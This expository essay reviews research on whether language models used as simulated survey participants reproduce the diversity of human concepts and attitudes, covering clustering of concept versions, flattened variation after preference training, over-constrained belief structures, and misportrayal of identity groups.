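Researchers who train or test a model on people's judgments must decide what to do when people disagree. Many average the judgments and compare the model with the result. In 1963 the psychologists Tucker and Messick warned that this "average person" may not resemble anyone who took part, as Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recall in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. If people hold several versions of a concept, there is no single "human concept" for a model to share, so researchers have to say whose version they mean.

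### How many versions of a concept people hold

Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 Americans and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each participant had one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more like it. Participants saw each of the 36 pairs twice and gave the same answer 88 percent of the time.

For each target, a clustering method then sorted participants into groups that answered alike. The method penalises extra groups, so it adds one only if that explains the answers much better. It also allows members of a group to disagree about as often as individuals contradicted themselves, so people's inconsistency alone should not create new groups. With up to 100 people per target, the team found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

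They estimated how many versions they had missed with a method that ecologists use to count species. In its simplest form, with *n* people,

total = versions found + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (versions with one holder)² / (2 × versions with two holders)

If 100 people held 10 versions of a concept, with four versions held by one person each and two held by two people each, the estimate would be 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. Using a refined formula, the team estimated that the population holds roughly 5 to 50 versions of each concept.

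Rare versions matter because no common version was shared by nearly everyone. The chance that two random people shared a version of a concept was only 14 to 70 percent for animals and 13 to 33 percent for politicians. If a share *p* of people hold the most common version, two random people will both hold it with probability *p*². For the politician people agreed about most, *p*² therefore cannot exceed 0.33, so *p* is at most 57 percent. A model with a single version of that politician would differ from at least 43 percent of Americans.

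People hardly noticed these differences. On most questions, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, regardless of how many actually did. A researcher who judges a proxy's answers by intuition may make the same mistake.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether words such as "slippery" applied to the same animals and politicians, and the number of versions was similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful, possibly because they understood "graceful" differently.

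The counts could be too high, because people answered each question twice in one session and may have remembered their first answer. If their answers were less consistent over several weeks, some apparent differences in concepts would be noise. The counts could also be too low, because the team asked few questions and recruited only Americans.

### A view that nobody holds

Suppose people rate from 0 to 1 how similar a penguin is to a whale and to a seal. Half think mainly about where the animals live and answer 0.8 both times. The other half think about their bodies and answer 0.2 both times. The table compares these people with three ways of simulating them. The last column is the average squared difference between a person's rating and the proxy's.

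| Source of ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation between the two ratings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | – |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | 0.09 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 at random for each question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Half the simulated people 0.2 throughout, half 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 |

A model that always answers 0.5 gets the average right, but its answer matches nobody's view. It also has the lowest squared error, so a researcher who picks a proxy by its accuracy about individuals would choose it. The last method reproduces the population perfectly but has a higher squared error, because it does not match each view to the person who holds it. The random method has the right average and spread for each question, but its simulated people have no consistent concept of a penguin.

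### Whether simulated populations vary as people do

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) looked for such differences in simulated populations. They tested ten openly available 7-billion-parameter models in five pairs. One model in each pair had preference training that the other lacked.

In one task, people twice chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. If everyone shared the same associations, two people's choices would differ about as much as one person's two choices. A word's score is the difference between two people's choices minus the difference between one person's two choices, divided by √2. For instance, if two people's colours for "optimism" were 45 units apart on average and one person's two colours were 20 apart, the score would be 25/√2, or 17.7.

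People averaged 15.8, and every model whose answers the team could analyse scored lower. For abstract words the models kept choosing a few predictable colours, such as green for "jealousy". For "skin", though, some models gave a wider range of tones than the human participants, who mostly chose light ones.

The other task repeated the comparisons of animals and politicians. Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a simulated population held more than one version of each concept. A few models without preference training reached the human level. Preference training lowered the probability by about 8 percentage points on average, although the Gemma models were an exception.

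The human benchmark for this task is uncertain. Murthy and colleagues, citing the study by Marti's team, give the probability that people hold more than one version of a concept as 43 percent for animals and 69 percent for politicians. But that study put the chance that everyone shares one version near zero for every word, which implies a benchmark close to 100 percent. If the higher figure is the right comparison, the models that seemed to reach the human level may have fallen short.

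The simulated participants disagreed at least as often as people do. But their disagreements rarely formed groups, as with the random ratings of penguins above. Adding unrelated or scrambled sentences from Wikipedia to the prompt produced more variety than describing a person's race, age and job. Variety of that kind is of little use to a researcher studying how people differ. The models were small and are now old, so the study cannot show how much variety a leading model would produce.

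### What later training changes

In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared six openly available models before and after later training that taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. That training could also include preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, which Murthy and colleagues tried to do.

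Lyman and colleagues first had the models speak as people who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as an atheist who dislikes Christians. The models gave an opinion consistent with the stated attitude nearly 80 percent of the time before the later training and about 60 percent of the time afterwards. A third of the prompts specified dislike. About a third of the responses were negative before the training, but only 9 percent were afterwards.

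They then repeated the founding study's task of listing four words for Democrats or Republicans, using the profiles of 1,322 Americans who had done it. The trained models were usually better at producing a usable list. Their lists mentioned social groups about as often as people's did, and in most cases gave clearer clues to the writer's party. But they were too positive, and further from people's lists in how extreme they were. People used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats. Training greatly reduced this difference in the models' lists, so a political scientist using them to study hostility between the parties would miss part of it.

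Training can therefore make a model better at playing a described person while narrowing the range of people it can play. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better and recommend testing both on the task at hand.

### Attitudes that fit together too neatly

A simulated population can match the human distribution of answers to every question and still combine those answers wrongly within individuals. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares constraint across 52 attitudes in 28 models with constraint among respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey.

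One of their measures is the share of all variation that a single dimension, such as left against right, can explain. If every pair of the 52 attitudes had the same correlation *r*, this share would be

(1 + 51*r*) / 52

Constraint would be 12 percent if *r* were 0.1 and 31 percent if *r* were 0.3. The models' constraint was substantially higher than people's. They exaggerated the main dimension and missed smaller ones, so a silicon sample would probably contain too few people who, for example, support strict gun laws but oppose abortion. Accounting for the demographic traits in the prompts reduced constraint far more in the models than in people, which suggests that those traits were making the simulated attitudes correlate.

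*Answering the persona, not the person* describes the same problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which are newer than the models Murthy and colleagues tested. Suchecki and Florès gave the models profiles of 14,000 Europeans and asked them 15 questions about attitudes. The profiles accounted for 19 percent of the variation in people's answers. In the simulated answers, the profiles produced variation equal to 62 percent of the total variation in people's answers for Gemini and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini.

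The researchers also estimated how many independent dimensions the answers covered. The measure runs from 1, if all 15 answers rise and fall together, to 15, if they are unrelated. People's answers scored 9.7, Gemini's 5.0 and GPT-5-mini's 5.3.

Both models were good at predicting what a typical person with a given profile would say. Their answers correlated with that typical answer at 0.59 and 0.55, while real people's answers correlated with it at 0.44. But the models' answers correlated with those of the particular person described at only 0.28 and 0.26. Asking the models again added only 12 percent of the variation that profiles leave unexplained in people. Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who guesses a stranger's opinions from a few cues. When they removed the most influential cue from the profile, the next one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

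Researchers may mistake this neatness for quality, because they usually welcome strong correlations and clear factors. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) advises evaluators to count it as a failure when simulated data have a cleaner structure than human data. It cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which the link between believing misinformation and intending to share it was stronger among simulated respondents than among people. Someone planning a campaign from those data might overestimate how much correcting false beliefs would reduce sharing.

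### Groups as outsiders see them

A model told which group a person belongs to may give outsiders' ideas of that group's views instead of the group's own. Much of the text that mentions blind people, for example, comes from people who can see. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this problem in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Across several studies, 3,200 participants either answered as members of their own group or imitated another group. The researchers then compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to see which set the models' answers resembled more. The comparison covered 16 identities and used six measures of similarity.

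One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in America. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and measure. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so others write much of the text that mentions it. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see "the images of crowds at the border". The researchers did not find this effect on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

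The models' answers also varied less than people's within nearly every group. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training models to predict text, which they think rewards the most likely answer and erases minority views. This explanation seems incomplete. If 60 percent of a group's writers say one thing and 40 percent say another, a model that gives the two statements probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 under the standard training loss, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.98. Prediction training therefore favors keeping the minority view at its true frequency.

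Later training is a more likely cause, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially uniform answers. But Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's answers were also too uniform, even though its developers had removed moralising responses from its later training data. Removing those responses is evidently not enough to prevent the uniformity.

Some changes to the prompt helped. For example, using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the temperature added variety, but GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they varied in meaning as much as people's. Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 descriptions of people generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with human-written ones, and found that the generated descriptions overemphasized race.

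A proxy also has to reproduce what people think of others. Khan and colleagues compared 193 people's ratings of 50 groups, such as Black transgender women, with ratings from five openly available models. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively.

The researchers measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the penguin example, the distance between people's ratings and a constant 0.5 is 0.3, even though the averages are identical. The average distance between models and people was 1.5 to 2 times the baseline of about 0.32 that the researchers calculated from the human ratings. How well the models matched people also varied by subgroup. For race, disability, nationality, language and social class, every model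 fell below four fifths on a ratio comparing its match across subgroups. US regulators use the same threshold to flag possible discrimination in hiring.

Some participants may have hidden their prejudices, so the models' harsher ratings could be closer to what people privately think. That would not explain why the models rated privileged groups more favourably than participants did, unless people hid that favouritism too. Such uneven errors could contribute to the large subgroup errors that Verasight found in synthetic polls. They also support Crockett and Messeri's warning that a varied set of personas can look more representative than it is.

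### Which people the tests represent

The human data in these comparisons also come from particular people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), the study of compression by Chen Shani's team, relies partly on ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1973 and 1975. American students rated how typical hundreds of items were of their categories, such as how typical an orange is of fruit. People who grew up with other fruit might give different ratings.

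*Position: Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs* (2026) argues that these benchmarks treat narrow, mostly Western samples as a universal standard, and that there is no reason to expect a model trained on text from around the world to organise concepts as one population does. A low score may then mean only that the model differs from that population, and even a high score cannot establish that its concepts are human-like in general.

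Some concepts have no counterpart in other cultures. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese *yuan*, roughly a fated affinity between people, which translators should not simply equate with the Spanish *destino*. If a model answered questions about *yuan* using the concept of destiny, its answers might seem sensible to a Spanish researcher but wrong to Chinese participants.

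There is a good reply to this objection for proxies, which only have to resemble the people a study is about, not humans in general. A researcher simulating American students can reasonably test a model against American students, however unusual they are. *Position*, a paper on giving human tests to AI systems, makes the related point that psychologists calibrate their tests to a specific population. The objection still applies to anyone who validates a proxy on Americans and then uses it to simulate Indonesians.

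The researchers also object that the tests assume stable concepts, whereas a model's apparent concepts can change with small changes in the prompt. The reply does not address this objection, and even a well-chosen human sample cannot fix the problem.

### A distribution of concepts

The requirement that a model share the human concept therefore has to become a requirement about a population. The model should reproduce the versions of the concept that people in the population hold, and how common each one is. For a population *G*, the probability of an answer is

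P(answer | *G*) = sum over versions *v* of P(answer | *v*) × P(*v* | *G*)

P(answer | *v*) describes how someone with a given version answers, and P(*v* | *G*) is the share of the population with that version. In the penguin example, both shares are 0.5. In a fishing town, 80 percent of people might compare animals by habitat. The average rating would then be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, even though the versions found there are also found elsewhere. A model could represent both versions perfectly and still mispredict the town's average rating because it had the wrong shares. To learn the shares, a researcher would normally have to ask people who live there.

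A study's question determines how much of the variation between people's concepts the model must reproduce. A linguist studying how biologists use "species" may need only the biologists' concept. Studies of disagreement need a model that keeps different people's concepts separate, and studies of how attitudes go together also need each simulated person to combine attitudes as real people do. Argyle and colleagues had already defined fidelity by comparison with "a range of human sub-populations", so researchers who care only about matching answers need the model to reproduce the distribution of these differences too.

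Murthy and colleagues estimated whether a simulated population held more than one version of a concept, but not whether real people hold the same versions. A model could therefore pass with three concepts of a penguin that no person has. A stricter test would give people and simulated respondents the same comparisons, sort them into groups together, and check whether each group contains both in similar proportions. A sample of 90 people per concept, about as many as Marti and colleagues had, would have a 1 percent chance of missing a version held by 5 percent of the population and about a 40 percent chance of missing one held by 1 percent. Studies of such small minorities would need many more people.
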